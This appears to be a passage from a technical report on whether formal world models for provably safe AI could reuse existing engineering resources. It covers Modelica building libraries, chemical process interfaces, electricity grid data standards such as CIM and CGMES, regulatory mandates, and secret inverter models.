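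The institutes share only a common core, which IEA EBC Annex 60's *Executive Summary* puts at more than 300 models. It holds what every group needed, such as the conservation of mass and energy, the properties of air and water, and basic pumps and valves. Each institute builds its own specialised models on top. Wetter and colleagues compare this to Linux, where many distributions share one kernel. A script copies the core into each library and changes the names to match, so users see a single library. The building researchers can rerun the script whenever the core changes, so corrections reach every copy. The Lean proof about reaction networks also reused earlier work by copying it, but only once.

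Before they could share components, the groups had to agree on what the connectors would carry. When streams of water or air meet, Modelica averages whatever property they carry, weighted by mass flow. Averaging enthalpy, the heat content per kilogram, is always correct, while averaging temperature, the more intuitive choice, gives a wrong result if the fluid's heat capacity changes with temperature. The groups chose enthalpy, as the Standard Library had, so their models could also connect to fluid components from outside the project.

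Their review process resembles Mathlib's. A second developer reads every change, and each model needs documentation, a scripted test and a validation against measurements, another simulator or an exact solution. If a change alters the saved result of any test, someone has to accept or reject the difference. These checks protect users less than Lean's kernel does, because a simulation test detects an error only if the error affects a saved result.

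Wetter and colleagues acknowledge funding from the US Department of Energy, the German economics ministry and a Flemish innovation agency. Governments therefore paid at least part of the cost that each of the four firms in the invented example would have left to the others. The institutes also put considerable effort of their own into rewriting old models to fit the core. Wetter and colleagues don't estimate how much modelling time this saved.

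When Annex 60 ended, the International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA) took over the core. It ran IBPSA Project 1 from 2017 to 2022, and since then a working group with no end date has continued the library. Wetter led the library work in Project 1 and chairs the working group. In June 2026 the Modelica Association's catalogue gave these dates:

| Library | Maintainer | Latest release | Latest activity |
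|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | IBPSA | September 2018 | June 2026 |
| Buildings | LBNL | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| AixLib | RWTH Aachen | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| IDEAS | KU Leuven | September 2025 | May 2026 |
| BuildingSystems | UdK Berlin | May 2017 (beta) | July 2025 |

The core is in better condition than its release date suggests. OpenModelica's *Version 4.0.0*, a documentation page from October 2025, describes the next release as still in development, but the French electricity company EDF already includes a copy of that release in its own open library, BuildSysPro. Wolfram distributes version 3 to users of its commercial software. *Modelica Buildings Library 13.0.0, 12.1.1 and 11.1.1 released* (2026) shows that LBNL also maintains two older versions of its library for people who aren't ready to upgrade. The Berlin library has done less well, since each institution still has to maintain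 whatever it has built on top of the core, even when the core itself is in good condition. IBPSA's list of libraries built around the core includes only those of LBNL and the three universities, leaving out EQUA, the only company among the original five groups.

This is good evidence for the accumulation view within one industry. Rival groups gave up their own versions of common parts, and outsiders such as EDF now reuse the result. But the groups had the advantages of a common language, nearly identical needs, public money and a leader who stayed for more than a decade. Of these, grid operators have at most the nearly identical needs.

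### Process models with and without their equations

Chemical engineers can reuse one another's models without seeing the equations. Their simulators calculate the flows, temperatures and compositions in a plant, and some of the most widely used, such as AspenTech's Aspen Plus, are proprietary. CAPE-OPEN is a standard interface for the parts of a simulator. It began as a European research project in the 1990s, and a non-profit network called CO-LaN now maintains it. If one company's model of a distillation column and another's package for calculating the properties of mixtures both follow the standard, an engineer can use them in a third company's simulator. The simulator gives the column model the composition, temperature and pressure of the feed, and the model returns the products.

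IDAES, an open-source library funded by the US Department of Energy, represents reactors, heat exchangers and columns as sets of equations in Python. Users can read and change the equations, and give a whole plant to an optimiser as a single problem.

The difference between the two approaches matters little for predicting what a plant will produce, but a great deal for proving something about it. A team with an IDAES-style model of the simple stirred tank could derive the limit on its total concentration, whereas a team with only a compiled CAPE-OPEN component would get a number for each feed it tried and could never rule out a higher one for the next feed.

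Modelica users have a similar interface standard, the Functional Mock-up Interface, which packages a model as a compiled program with a description of its inputs and outputs. A system model can also combine open equations with compiled components. For example, MultiPhaseMixtureMedia, a free Modelica library in the Association's catalogue, can get fluid properties from CAPE-OPEN software. The plant's equations may then be open while the fluid's are hidden, so a proof about the plant would have to assume something about the values the software returns.

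### HASH's supply-chain models

Logistics offers much less evidence of reuse. The most relevant attempt is the library that the start-up HASH built in SAILS, its ARIA project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The processes HASH set out to model include launching a new product, deciding how much safety stock to hold and dealing with shipments that get too warm (HASH, *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains*, 2025).

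One of HASH's partners at Oxford, Adrián Puerto Aubel, recommends Petri nets for this. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move tokens between places. If a token stands for a batch of vaccine, a transition could move it from "in transit" to "quarantined" when the truck gets too warm, and the batch could return to distribution only through "inspected". A program can then search every possible sequence of moves and confirm that no quarantined batch reaches a hospital uninspected. Another Oxford partner, David Parker, co-created PRISM, a tool that does such checks for probabilistic systems. These models could therefore support a proof more directly than most simulation models.

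It is much less clear whether anyone else can reuse them. HASH has released general tools, including an open-source engine for storing linked data, and has built a Petri net editor called Petrinaut. But its announcements don't link to a public copy of the SAILS library or give an example of an outside team importing a model from it. In *HASH* (2026), an ARIA interview from June, HASH's founder and chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, still described moving from technical foundations to real-world applications as the goal for the coming year.

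The interview also suggests that much of the money goes into learning how each company works. Vilkinsons said that a supply chain that looks like ten steps might contain 50 steps and 20 branches, with several policies for escalating problems. Company data often leaves out the decisions that shape how the system works, and only the people who make those decisions know about them. This fits the locality view. A quarantine rule might be similar at many firms, but someone has to interview each firm's staff to learn its exceptions. Vilkinsons nevertheless expects the lessons from pharmaceuticals to transfer to many other domains. That may be true of the interviewing method and the software even if most of the models are not reused elsewhere.

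### A valve that never closes

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a water pipe in the wall, where the insulation meets the brick, will not freeze. With the room at 20°C and conductances of 5 for the insulation and 20 for the brick, the joint stays above freezing as long as the outside air is warmer than −5°C. A simulation at −4.5°C gives a joint temperature of 0.4°C, so the pipe looks safe. But the insulation's conductance may be known only to lie between 4 and 6. At 4, less heat reaches the pipe from the room, the joint is at −0.4°C and the pipe freezes. A proof covering every conductance in the range would give a limit of −4°C. A Modelica simulation uses one value per run, and the library's conductor includes no guidance on which values to try.

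The Association's catalogue includes a free library for writing formal requirements. An engineer could use it to state in Modelica that the pipe must not freeze, but the requirement is checked only in the runs someone simulates.

A harder problem is that simulation library developers alter the physics to help the solver. According to IEA EBC Annex 60, models in the building core must have smooth equations, and a small change in one variable must always have some effect on the others. A tightly closed valve breaks the second rule because no water flows whatever the pressure, so the library's valves always leak a little. This is harmless for estimating a building's annual energy use, but it could hide an accident in a safety proof, since a leaking valve slowly relieves pressure that would build up behind a closed one.

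The core's standard model of air has a similar shortcut. To make the calculation faster, it keeps water as vapour however humid the air becomes, so a specification that no water condenses on the electrical equipment would hold in every run. Modelica's rules for connectors can also make results misleading. If a user forgets to connect one end of a thermal conductor, the compiler assumes that no heat passes through that end, and the model still runs.

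The core's developers have to document assumptions and limitations such as these, and they specify the temperature range in which its fluid models are valid. A team writing a formal library could turn many of these notes into the conditions of its theorems and reuse the validation data. It would still have to go through the components one at a time and replace each numerical convenience with the true law or a bound that covers it.

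### How far translation into provers has got

ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), from a workshop that March, describes existing modelling languages, including Modelica, as "not adequate to express or version-control probabilistic models of real-world systems", and as even less suitable for proving that an AI controller meets its specification. The judgement is background to the report's case for a new language, which ARIA was about to fund, and the report describes no test of Modelica.

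The criticism is strongest on probability. Modelica users can buy a library for varying parameters at random or download one for generating noise, so they can estimate how often a pipe would freeze. But Modelica has no standard way to state a set of possible distributions and prove a bound that holds for all of them, as guaranteed safe AI requires. The criticism seems too harsh on version control, at least for ordinary models. Condie and colleagues point out that a Modelica model is a plain text file, which people can compare and track like any other code. The building researchers had managed more than 1,000 changes to their core this way by the time their project reported.

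Proofs about Modelica models first need a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each model means. *A Rewriting-Logic-Based Technique for Modeling Thermal Systems* (2010) notes that Modelica had none, so the precise meaning of a model depended on the simulation tool. The Modelica Association now maintains test models for checking whether tools follow its written specification, and LBNL tests its library with several compilers. Agreement between compilers is reassuring, but it doesn't replace the formal definition that a proof needs.

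*Towards a UTP semantics for Modelica*, by Foster, Thiele and colleagues, begins to define a formal semantics for the language in the proof assistant Isabelle. It covers a core subset of Modelica and starts from models that a compiler has already flattened into a single list of equations and simplified. Anyone who relies on a proof based on this semantics must therefore trust that the compiler processed the model correctly.

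That work includes deriving equations that the model implies but does not contain. Suppose two metal blocks touch so closely that they always have the same temperature. One needs 1,000 joules to warm by a degree and the other needs 3,000, and a heater supplies 100 watts to the first. The model includes the equation $T_1 = T_2$, but no equation for how the heat divides between the blocks. The compiler has to derive that the two temperatures also change at the same rate, so $T_1' = T_2'$. It can then calculate that both blocks warm by 0.025 degrees a second and that 75 watts pass into the second. Joining components from a library often creates hidden equations like this one. *The Mathematical Foundations of Physical Systems Modeling Languages* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Malandain, 2020) studies the more difficult case of models that switch between modes, each with its own equations, such as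 a model of a system whose valves open and close.

*A Real-Analytic Approach to Differential-Algebraic Dynamic Logic* (Hellwig and Platzer, 2025) provides rules for proving that such steps are correct. Hellwig and Platzer use the rules to show that a pendulum's original equations are equivalent to the simplified form that a solver needs. They also give exact conditions for splitting a model with several modes into separate parts, which others had done without proof. Their logic also accepts inequalities, so an engineer could write that the insulation's conductance lies between 4 and 6 and prove the −4°C limit directly. Hellwig and Platzer describe the rules as groundwork for later integration with large modelling frameworks, so nobody can yet load the Standard Library and prove properties of its models.

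The most practical route at present may be a compiler that exports a model's equations to other programs. Condie and colleagues built one, Rumoca, because engineers often write the same model three times, for simulation, optimisation and symbolic analysis, with no guarantee that the versions agree. Rumoca can translate one Modelica file into formats for several optimisation, machine-learning and simulation tools. It doesn't support any proof assistants, but a developer can add a format by writing a template.

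A template for Lean would be a small project, and AI could probably write most of it, but establishing trust in the output would take longer. Rumoca's developers used AI coding agents heavily and found that the agents often fixed a bug's visible symptom without fixing its cause in an earlier stage of the compiler. If a bug like that dropped the brick from the wall, Lean would still check the proof, but the theorem would be about the insulation alone.

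## What electricity grid data standards share and what they leave out

The building researchers agreed on equations, whereas electricity companies have agreed only on a common way to describe their grids to one another. Their standard is the Common Information Model (CIM), which catalogues a grid's components, their properties and how they connect. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it in two series. IEC 61970 covers models of the grid itself, and IEC 61968 covers exchanges with a utility's other systems, such as those for metering and maintenance. European operators exchange whole grid models using a narrower version, the Common Grid Model Exchange Standard (CGMES), which their association, ENTSO-E, developed.

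CIM supplies mainly a shared vocabulary, not a shared world model. Companies share a vocabulary if they use "rated voltage" for the same quantity, and they share data if each can obtain the other's values. A safety proof needs the equations that describe how the grid behaves, and companies share a model of that behaviour only if they use the same equations and so calculate the same consequences from those values.

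### One transformer, from its nameplate to a voltage

*Reconciling Tap-Changing Transformer Models*, by Cano, Mojumdar and Orcajo, shows where the equations are needed, using the example of an 80 MVA transformer that connects a 220 kV network to a 132 kV one. Its nameplate gives a resistance of 1% and a reactance of 12%. A tap changer on the 220 kV winding has 21 positions, 1% apart, which change the number of turns in use so that the operator can adjust the voltage on the 132 kV side.

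Hagreis's *PowerTransformer* explains to Dutch grid operators how to enter such a transformer in CIM. The modeller creates one object for the transformer and one for each winding. Each winding has its own electrical values and a terminal, which attaches it to a point in the network. The tap changer is a separate object belonging to the 220 kV winding. The modeller converts the percentages to ohms, so a reactance of 12% becomes 72.6 ohms as seen from the 220 kV side. Hagreis assumes for now that the three phases carry equal loads, but acknowledges that distribution networks are essentially unbalanced.

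CGMES spreads this information over several files. *Grid Modelling Annex 1* (2024), a guide from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, groups them as physical, situation and solution data. The physical files describe the windings and the range of the tap changer, and seldom change. The situation file holds the present tap position along with loads and generation, and an operator may send a new file for every hour of the day. The solution files hold the results of the sender's power-flow calculation, such as the voltage at each point.

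The receiver's software then has to turn the files into something it can calculate with. For example, according to the *Import* documentation for PowSyBl, an open-source library for grid calculations, PowSyBl joins the two windings into a single transformer and takes the tap position from the situation file. If that file has no position, it uses one from the solution file or the normal position in the equipment file.

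To get a voltage, the software also needs a formula, and Cano and colleagues found two in textbooks and widely used programs. Let $a$ be the number of turns in use on the tapped winding divided by the normal number, and $z$ the impedance from the nameplate. The voltages $v_1$ (on the 220 kV side) and $v_2$ (on the 132 kV side) and the current $i$ are fractions of their rated values. The formulas are

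$$v_2 = \frac{v_1 - z\,i}{a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_2 = \frac{v_1 - a^2 z\,i}{a}.$$

The formula on the left puts all the impedance in the tapped winding, and the one on the right puts it all in the other winding. In reality both windings contribute, but manufacturers seldom publish the split. At the normal tap, $a$ is 1 and the formulas agree. At the lowest tap, $a$ is 0.9, so the formula on the right gives a 19% smaller voltage drop.

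Suppose the 220 kV side is at exactly 220 kV and the transformer carries its full rated current at the lowest tap, all of it reactive (the kind of current that magnetises motors but delivers no net energy). The left-hand formula gives 129.1 kV on the other side, and the right-hand one 132.4 kV. If the specification requires at least 130 kV, only the program using the left-hand formula reports a violation. Cano and colleagues recommend splitting the impedance equally when nobody knows the true split, which gives 130.7 kV.

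A full current that is purely reactive is an extreme case. When the current delivers only real power, the two voltages are nearly equal in magnitude, but their phase angles differ by about 1.3 degrees. This difference matters because angles determine how power divides between routes, and the angle difference across the direct line in the three-bus grid was only 3.4 degrees.

The vocabulary of the Common Information Model (CIM) did not by itself determine how transformers that control the phase angle behave, so ENTSO-E published equations for them in a separate paper, *Phase Shift Transformers Modelling* (2014). The paper links each quantity in the equations to a CIM attribute. A formal library could use the equations almost unchanged, provided it kept their assumption that resistance is negligible.

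### One European grid in two programs

Cano and colleagues compared formulas, not imports of a CIM file. *Revision of the 2020 TYNDP dataset for powerflow solution* (Linnert and Burkard, 2021) documents a case in which two commercial programs, PSS ODMS and PowerFactory, read the same files differently. The files were a European planning dataset that joins 28 network models, from Portugal to Estonia. PowerFactory imported the dataset without trouble, but Linnert and Burkard had to correct some major modelling errors before PSS ODMS could use it.

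The programs then gave different totals for the load in Portugal because they treated one type of CIM object differently. This object, called an equivalent injection, stands in for equipment that the model leaves out, such as a neighbour's grid. PSS ODMS treated equivalent injections as loads, and PowerFactory treated them as voltage sources. PowSyBl instead turns an equivalent injection into a generator if it is inside the grid, and makes it part of a special boundary line if it is at the border.

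A load takes a fixed amount of power, whereas a voltage source holds its voltage steady and supplies whatever power that requires. Treating an equivalent injection as one or the other could change whether a line exceeds its limit. For example, an equivalent injection at bus 2 of the three-bus grid supplies nothing at first, and then the town's demand rises from 0.9 to 1.1. If bus 2 is a load fixed at zero, the generator at bus 1 has to supply the extra power, and the direct line carries 0.73, above its limit of 0.7. If bus 2 is a source and supplies the extra 0.2, the direct line carries only 0.67.

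The real effect was much smaller. Linnert and Burkard describe the two sets of power-flow results as almost identical. Part of the difference in Portugal's load may be only a difference in accounting, since one program counted the injections as load. Their poster shows that conforming files can be read in more than one way, but it doesn't show that large errors are common.

Programs can also agree almost perfectly. *An Open Synthetic Test System for the Jordanian Transmission Grid* (2026) compares two open-source packages, pandapower and MATPOWER, on the same invented network and reports a largest voltage difference of about five parts in a quadrillion. Both packages were solving the same equations, and the network has no transformers that change taps under load, so the disagreement that Cano and colleagues describe could hardly arise. In *Simulating the Smart Grid* (2013), the results from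 four simulators on a standard 14-bus test grid varied more, especially in reactive power. One of the four models had an extra reactive load at bus 9, so the programs did not all start from the same data.

### How European operators adopted the standard

Adoption took a long time. In November 2003 EPRI, a research institute for the US electricity industry, was already reporting its fifth round of tests in which software vendors tried out CIM-based standards. European transmission operators tested a CIM format in March 2009, and all 42 members of ENTSO-E committed to it that year so that they could combine their national models for joint planning and, later, for daily operations. An EU regulation of July 2009 added a legal reason by requiring ENTSO-E to adopt common tools for coordinating the network.

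ENTSO-E's *Interoperability Test “CIM for System Development and Operations” 2010* (2010) describes a week in Brussels when 15 vendors tried to exchange models. They could not run six of the 31 defined tests because there were no suitable test models. Many of the other exchanges succeeded, though the report concludes that complete interoperability between all the tools "could not be seen". One problem was the sign convention for power at a bus, and the participants proposed counting loads as positive.

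PowSyBl's developers later ran into a similar problem. The official documentation for one CIM object, which records the power left unaccounted for at a bus, defines power entering the grid as positive. Every reference file the developers used had the opposite sign, so they adopted the files' convention. A program that followed the documentation would read a surplus in those files as a shortage.

ENTSO-E adopted CGMES in 2013 and began certifying software. A supplier declares that its program conforms, an assessor tests it on standard networks, and ENTSO-E lists the exact version in a public register. ENTSO-E's *CIM Conformity and Interoperability* lists a tool from RTE, the French transmission operator, with a declaration from November 2014. Programs from most of the large vendors followed. Only two programs in the register conform to CGMES 3.0, which dates from 2021. ENTSO-E warns that an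 attestation covers only certain functions and does not confirm that a program meets every requirement of a particular business process.

Even a program with an attestation can change a model when re-exporting it. DIgSILENT's *Why is my CGMES model changed when reexporting it from PowerFactory?* explains that some fields, such as the length of a line, are optional in CGMES but mandatory in PowerFactory. If the sender left one out, PowerFactory fills in a default. According to DIgSILENT, this seldom affects a power-flow calculation, but a proof that used the line's length would rely on the default instead of a measured value.

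ENTSO-E therefore had to regulate the calculation as well as the files. Its *Quality of CGMES Datasets and Calculations for System Operations* (2016) specifies that operators should use a particular numerical method, let transformers adjust their taps during the calculation, and accept a solution once the error is within half a megawatt. It also has dozens of plausibility checks. For example, two transformers operating in parallel should have the same tap position, because otherwise power can circulate between them. The document grew from 31 pages in the 2016 edition to 115 in the 2020 edition.

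### Ofgem's mandate in Britain

In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem required companies to publish network models for outsiders. The companies that run local distribution networks have long had to publish statements about their networks, so that anyone who wants to connect a wind farm or a factory can see where there is room. These statements used spreadsheets and text. Ofgem's *Key enablers for DSO and the long term development statement* (2019) made the case for CIM instead, and Ofgem's *The Common Information Model (CIM) regulatory approach* (2022) argued that standard data would avoid duplicated effort. An industry working group worked on the details from August 2021 to April 2023. In April 2024, Ofgem (2024) made the new format a condition of the companies' licences.

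The companies published their first CIM files on 28 November 2025, six years after Ofgem began to argue for them. TNEI's *Adopting Common Information Model (CIM) and Common Grid Model Exchange Specification (CGMES)* reviews the files from all 14 licensed operators. TNEI sells one of the two programs that conform to CGMES 3.0, so it benefits from the mandate, but its review is fairly critical. Some impedances are outside the expected range. Several models contain small islands, groups of equipment not connected to the rest of the grid, which suggests something is missing. Operators name equipment differently, and some take days to approve a request for the files.

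The first release contains only equipment data. It leaves out operating conditions, such as how much power customers take and generators supply, and users cannot easily identify which switches are normally open. Running a realistic power flow therefore requires added assumptions. TNEI judged that the files were not quite ready for load-flow studies or connection design in most practical cases. Short-circuit and capacity data were due on 29 May 2026, and solved cases on 30 November 2026. The solved cases let users compare their own calculations with the operator's, which is the best available check that both interpret the files in the same way.

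UK Power Networks' *LTDS CIM* notes that Britain's own profiles add to CGMES and deviate from it. Ofgem keeps them close to the international standard because the data would otherwise be less useful in the long run. Even so, software that reads a European file may need changes to read a British one.

### Test grids, open software and what a formal library could import

Researchers who could not get confidential network data created their own. Many of them use the simple file format from MATPOWER, a free package for power-flow calculations. The format has tables of buses, generators and lines. PGLib-OPF is a collection of networks in that format for comparing methods of optimising power flow. Texas A&M University publishes synthetic grids, which resemble real American ones in size and structure but contain no confidential data. A few real networks are public too. *AC Power Flow Data in MATPOWER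 and QCQP Format* (2016) made French and European network data available to researchers.

MATPOWER's format covers far less than CIM, but its manual gives the equations for every row of the tables, including where the model places a transformer's impedance. Someone who formalised those equations in Lean could state exactly what a MATPOWER file means, which is not yet possible for most CIM files.

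| Source | What a formal library could import | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| CIM and CGMES | Definitions of equipment and connections, with consistency rules | Most of the equations |
| British network files | Site data | Equations, and evidence that the values are right |
| MATPOWER | Power-flow equations | Dynamics and most controls |
| PGLib-OPF and synthetic grids | Test cases | Evidence about any real grid |
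| PowSyBl | Explicit rules for turning files into calculable models | A proof that the rules preserve the grid's behaviour |

The CIM definitions would be the easiest to translate. For example, ENTSO-E requires a generator's maximum output to be at least its minimum. In Lean, this rule could be part of the definition of a generator, just as positive mass is part of the definition of a particle, so nobody could load a generator that broke it. Licensing should not be an obstacle, since ENTSO-E releases the CGMES vocabulary files under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Introduction*, the opening page of an unofficial reference site.

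Test grids would also help a library's authors check whether their theorems are useful. A correct theorem can be useless if no grid satisfies its assumptions. Applying it to a hundred public networks would expose that quickly, and would also show whether its bounds are tight enough to be informative. But success on these grids would be little evidence that the library's models are valid. The Jordanian network has no dynamics and no model of how inverters behave, so it could not reveal an error in how the library models either.

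PowSyBl's rules are valuable because they reveal simplifications that other software keeps hidden. One rule covers series compensators, which change the reactance of a route. If both ends of the device are at the same voltage level, PowSyBl imports it as a closed switch and ignores its electrical values. Suppose an engineer adds a reactor that doubles the reactance of the direct line in the three-bus grid. Each route then carries 0.45 of the 0.9 units. A program that ignored the reactor would calculate only 0.3 on the route through bus 2, a third too little, and a safety proof based on the imported model would contain the same error. Because the rule is public, a library's authors could find it and replace it.

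### Whether the mandates made sharing happen

Ofgem's mandate was probably decisive in getting British network operators to share real network data. Each operator pays to prepare its files, while most of the benefit goes to developers and software firms, so no operator had much reason to go first. This resembles the problem of the four firms that each wait for the others to build a library. Ofgem solved it by making all the operators pay at once. Some operators moved before the deadline. Northern Powergrid put early examples online for anyone to load into their own software, but the requirement was already on its way by then.

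The European case is less clear. Transmission operators run one interconnected grid and need one another's models to keep it stable, and they had tested a CIM format before the 2009 regulation. The law probably made their cooperation faster and harder to abandon, but they would have needed some common format without it, and they already had one older than CIM. They also share mainly with each other, so much of what they exchange is closer to a club good than a public good.

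Neither mandate produced a shared model of behaviour. A regulator can easily check whether a company has published a file in the right format and on time. It is harder to check whether the impedances are correct, and harder still to specify what every program should calculate from them. MATPOWER and PowSyBl come closest to shared equations, and people built and opened them without a licence condition requiring it. A formal grid library would probably need both regulators to make operators release site data and researchers or funders to supply the component laws.

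Ofgem's experience also suggests how long the compulsory part might take. Ofgem first argued for CIM seven years before the deadline for solved cases, even though the vocabulary already existed and the companies already had a duty to publish. A mandate for formal models would have to start at an earlier stage, because someone would first have to write the equations for the companies to use.

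## Who owns infrastructure models and when ownership blocks reuse

Ofgem could make British network companies publish their data because the companies need its licence to operate. Most people who hold part of an infrastructure model are under no such pressure and can keep it to themselves. Whether this stops others from building a library depends on which layer they hold and how they restrict access to it.

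### Who holds each layer

Nobody owns a theorem or a law of physics, and copyright protects only the files in which someone wrote it down. A team that can't accept the licence on a formal model of a water tank may therefore write its own from the same equations, but it then has to repeat work that a library should have saved it.

A trade secret can stop the team altogether. Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep hidden, such as the control program of a solar inverter. In the United States and the European Union, rivals may still work out the secret themselves, so manufacturers often add contracts that forbid taking the product apart and encryption that makes it difficult.

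| Layer | Usual holder | Means of closing it | Gain from closing | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mathematics | Universities and volunteers | Copyright in the files | Very little | Other people extend and repair it |
| Component laws | Everyone, for textbook physics; manufacturers, for control software | Trade secrecy, encryption | Rivals can't copy the product | Customers can connect the product to a grid |
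| System models | Operators, consultants, software vendors | Copyright, contract | The holder can sell the model again | Partners can check it and join it to theirs |
| Site data | Operators and plant owners | Contract, security law | Attackers and competitors learn less | Developers can see where there is room to connect |

Ownership is a particular problem for component laws, which describe how each part of a system behaves. A grid library needs the law for a power line, which is in standard textbooks, but also the law for an inverter, which may be known only to its manufacturer.

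### Where ARIA drew the line

Under ARIA's 2024 thesis, the teams building the modelling language and the proof checker had to work in public, with permissively licensed code and open-access papers. They could patent an invention only if they pledged not to use the patent aggressively. Dalrymple argues that open work spreads faster, and that a patchwork of proprietary rights would complicate a global system the tools might one day support, in which countries and companies check safety certificates for one another's AI systems. The machine-learning team would protect most of its inventions as trade secrets, because its methods could also make AI easier to misuse.

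Application teams could treat their models, libraries and control systems as their own property "in the ordinary way". The thesis doesn't explain why, but it may be because Dalrymple wanted entrepreneurs to build products with the tools.

The second reason for open tools also applies to models. A foreign regulator who can't read the world model could confirm every step of a safety proof but wouldn't know what the proof is about. The developer could let a few auditors read the model under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would have to trust the auditors.

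In the 2026 revision, Ammann again allows proprietary applications because they could help bring verified work into commercial use. The tools remain open by default to encourage reuse, outside scrutiny and compatibility between systems. They are to include a library of results about how models combine.

Both versions keep the languages and general mathematics open and let each team decide whether to open its component laws. A team that formalises the textbook law of a power line may therefore keep it closed, even though it contains no secret, and the next team has to write it again. ARIA could avoid this by requiring teams to open any component law that contains no manufacturer's secrets, while letting them keep their system models and site data closed. Modelica's libraries have been split between free and commercial in roughly this way for decades.

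### Solar plants that no model reproduced

Inverters are the best-documented example of a component whose governing equations are kept secret. They convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into the grid's alternating current. An inverter's response to a fault depends mostly on software, whereas much of a conventional generator's response follows from the textbook physics of a heavy spinning machine.

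Suppose a solar plant is at bus 2 of the three-bus grid, with the generator at bus 1 and the town at bus 3. The town takes 1.2 units of power, 0.4 from the plant and 0.8 from the generator. The direct line between the generator and the town carries two-thirds of the generator's power and one-third of the plant's, a total of 0.67, which is just under the line's limit of 0.7.

Lightning then strikes nearby and the voltage dips for a tenth of a second. If the inverters ride through the dip, the grid keeps running as before. If their software disconnects the plant, the generator has to supply all 1.2 units, and the direct line is overloaded because it now carries 0.8. An engineer can't predict which will happen from the network equations alone.

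Real plants have disconnected or cut their output like this many times. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids. NERC (2025) analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly reduced their output by nearly 15,000 MW in total, about two-thirds of it between 2020 and 2024. It lists poor modelling among the causes. According to NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2025), planning studies had not predicted the major events, and NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, from the grid engineers' association ESIG, describes a 2022 disturbance near Odessa, Texas. Investigators studied about 1,700 MW of inverter-based plants, and none of the plants' models, neither the simpler ones nor the detailed electromagnetic ones, reproduced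 how the plants had ridden through the fault.

Planners use two kinds of inverter model. A generic model has published equations and adjustable parameters, so it can represent many makes of inverter. A manufacturer's own model represents one product, and its equations are often hidden. NERC recommends generic models for studies of a whole interconnected grid and equipment-specific models for detailed work, such as deciding whether a new plant may connect. In its guidance, NERC asks owners to submit both, but few do.

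In comments that NERC collected on a proposed standard, the utility AEP objected to the preference for generic models. AEP argued that a generic model may not be the best representation of a plant even in the largest studies, and that manufacturers and planners should choose which model to use. If AEP is right, planners sometimes have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read.

Hidden equations also make disagreements between models hard to resolve. In ESIG's *Quint Webinar QA* (2023), a participant reported often seeing two customers receive different, incompatible manufacturer's models for the same generator. An engineer who can't see the equations can run both models and confirm that the results differ, but she can't find the line where the two diverge.

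### How much of the failure was due to secrecy

Secrecy doesn't explain everything. For 150 plants, NERC also compared the settings that owners reported from the field with those in the models planners use for whole interconnected grids.

| Setting | Plants where the field setting matched the planners' model |
|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in grid frequency | 87% |
| How strongly it responds when frequency is too high | 30% |
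| How strongly it responds when frequency is too low | 46% |
| How far frequency may fall before it responds | 35% |

These settings appear in the generic models, whose equations anyone can read, so publishing more equations would not have corrected them. Quint's NERC slides, *IBR Modeling Update*, describe default parameters as pervasive across the industry. NERC's *Industry Webinar* lists other faults, such as models of a single inverter instead of the whole plant, which it calls useless to planners. *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficincies*, from the regional reliability organisation MRO, attributes many of the problems to a lack of "ownership, accountability, and technical rigor". "Ownership" here means taking responsibility for a model, which many legal owners had evidently not done.

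Dependence on manufacturers made this worse. NERC extended the deadline for its survey by two months because so few owners had answered. Many said they couldn't fill in the form without substantial help from manufacturers or consultants, and several relied on them entirely. Some major owners had trouble obtaining even the basic settings of their own plant controllers, and a library can't make up for missing site data like this.

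The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, has ordered it to address both problems by writing standards on sharing data and validating models (*Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources*, 2023).

### Why running a model is not enough for a proof

An encrypted model is still useful for simulation. According to technical advice published by AEMC, Australia's energy rule-maker, a complete black box shows a user only the inputs and outputs. Some suppliers also expose a few parameters so that the user can tune the model.

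Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the solar plant delivers at least 0.3 units after any voltage dip. She runs the black box for dips to 50% of normal voltage, 51%, 52% and so on, and the output is at least 0.35 every time. If she also knew that the output never changes by more than $K$ units for each unit of voltage, she could cover the gaps. No dip is more than half a percentage point from one she tested, so the output is always at least

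$$0.35 - 0.005K.$$

With $K = 5$, this is 0.325, and the proof succeeds. But when an inverter disconnects, its output jumps to zero, so no value of $K$ is large enough. A plant that disconnected only for dips to between 61.3% and 61.7% would pass all her tests. She could rule this out by reading the equations, or by trusting a manufacturer's assurance that there are no jumps.

Real inverters also respond to how a dip develops over time. With ten possible voltages at each of twenty moments, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories, and a computer testing a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. A proof from the equations could cover all of them at once, as the water-tank proof covers every sequence of permitted flows.

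Specialists can sometimes prove things about a compiled model without its source code, because machine code has an exact meaning, but this takes much more work. Encryption hides the machine code too, and a licence may forbid this analysis. An engineer could instead fit her own equations to the black box's outputs, but she would have no guarantee that they match between the points she tested. Quint also dislikes fitted models for planning studies, and told ESIG's webinar that models should reflect the actual equipment and not be "a curve fit representation".

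### Who can read the equations in Australia

Australia requires disclosure, but mostly to the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the eastern and southern grid. AEMO had relied on simulations to keep the grid secure, and in November 2016 it asked for stronger rules on models. Its *Rule Change Request* cites lessons from the blackout of South Australia that September. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) agreed in its *National Electricity Amendment (Generating System Model Guidelines) Rule 2017* (2017).

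Under AEMC's text of the rule, equipment owners must give AEMO and the relevant network companies diagrams of their control systems showing every gain, delay and limit, and an encrypted model that runs in standard software. Only AEMO receives the source code. According to AEMO's *PSMG Draft Determination and Report*, other companies entitled to a model receive a "black-boxed" one. AEMO's *Guideline for Preparation of a Releasable User Guide* requires owners to write instructions that let someone with no prior knowledge of the plant run the encrypted version.

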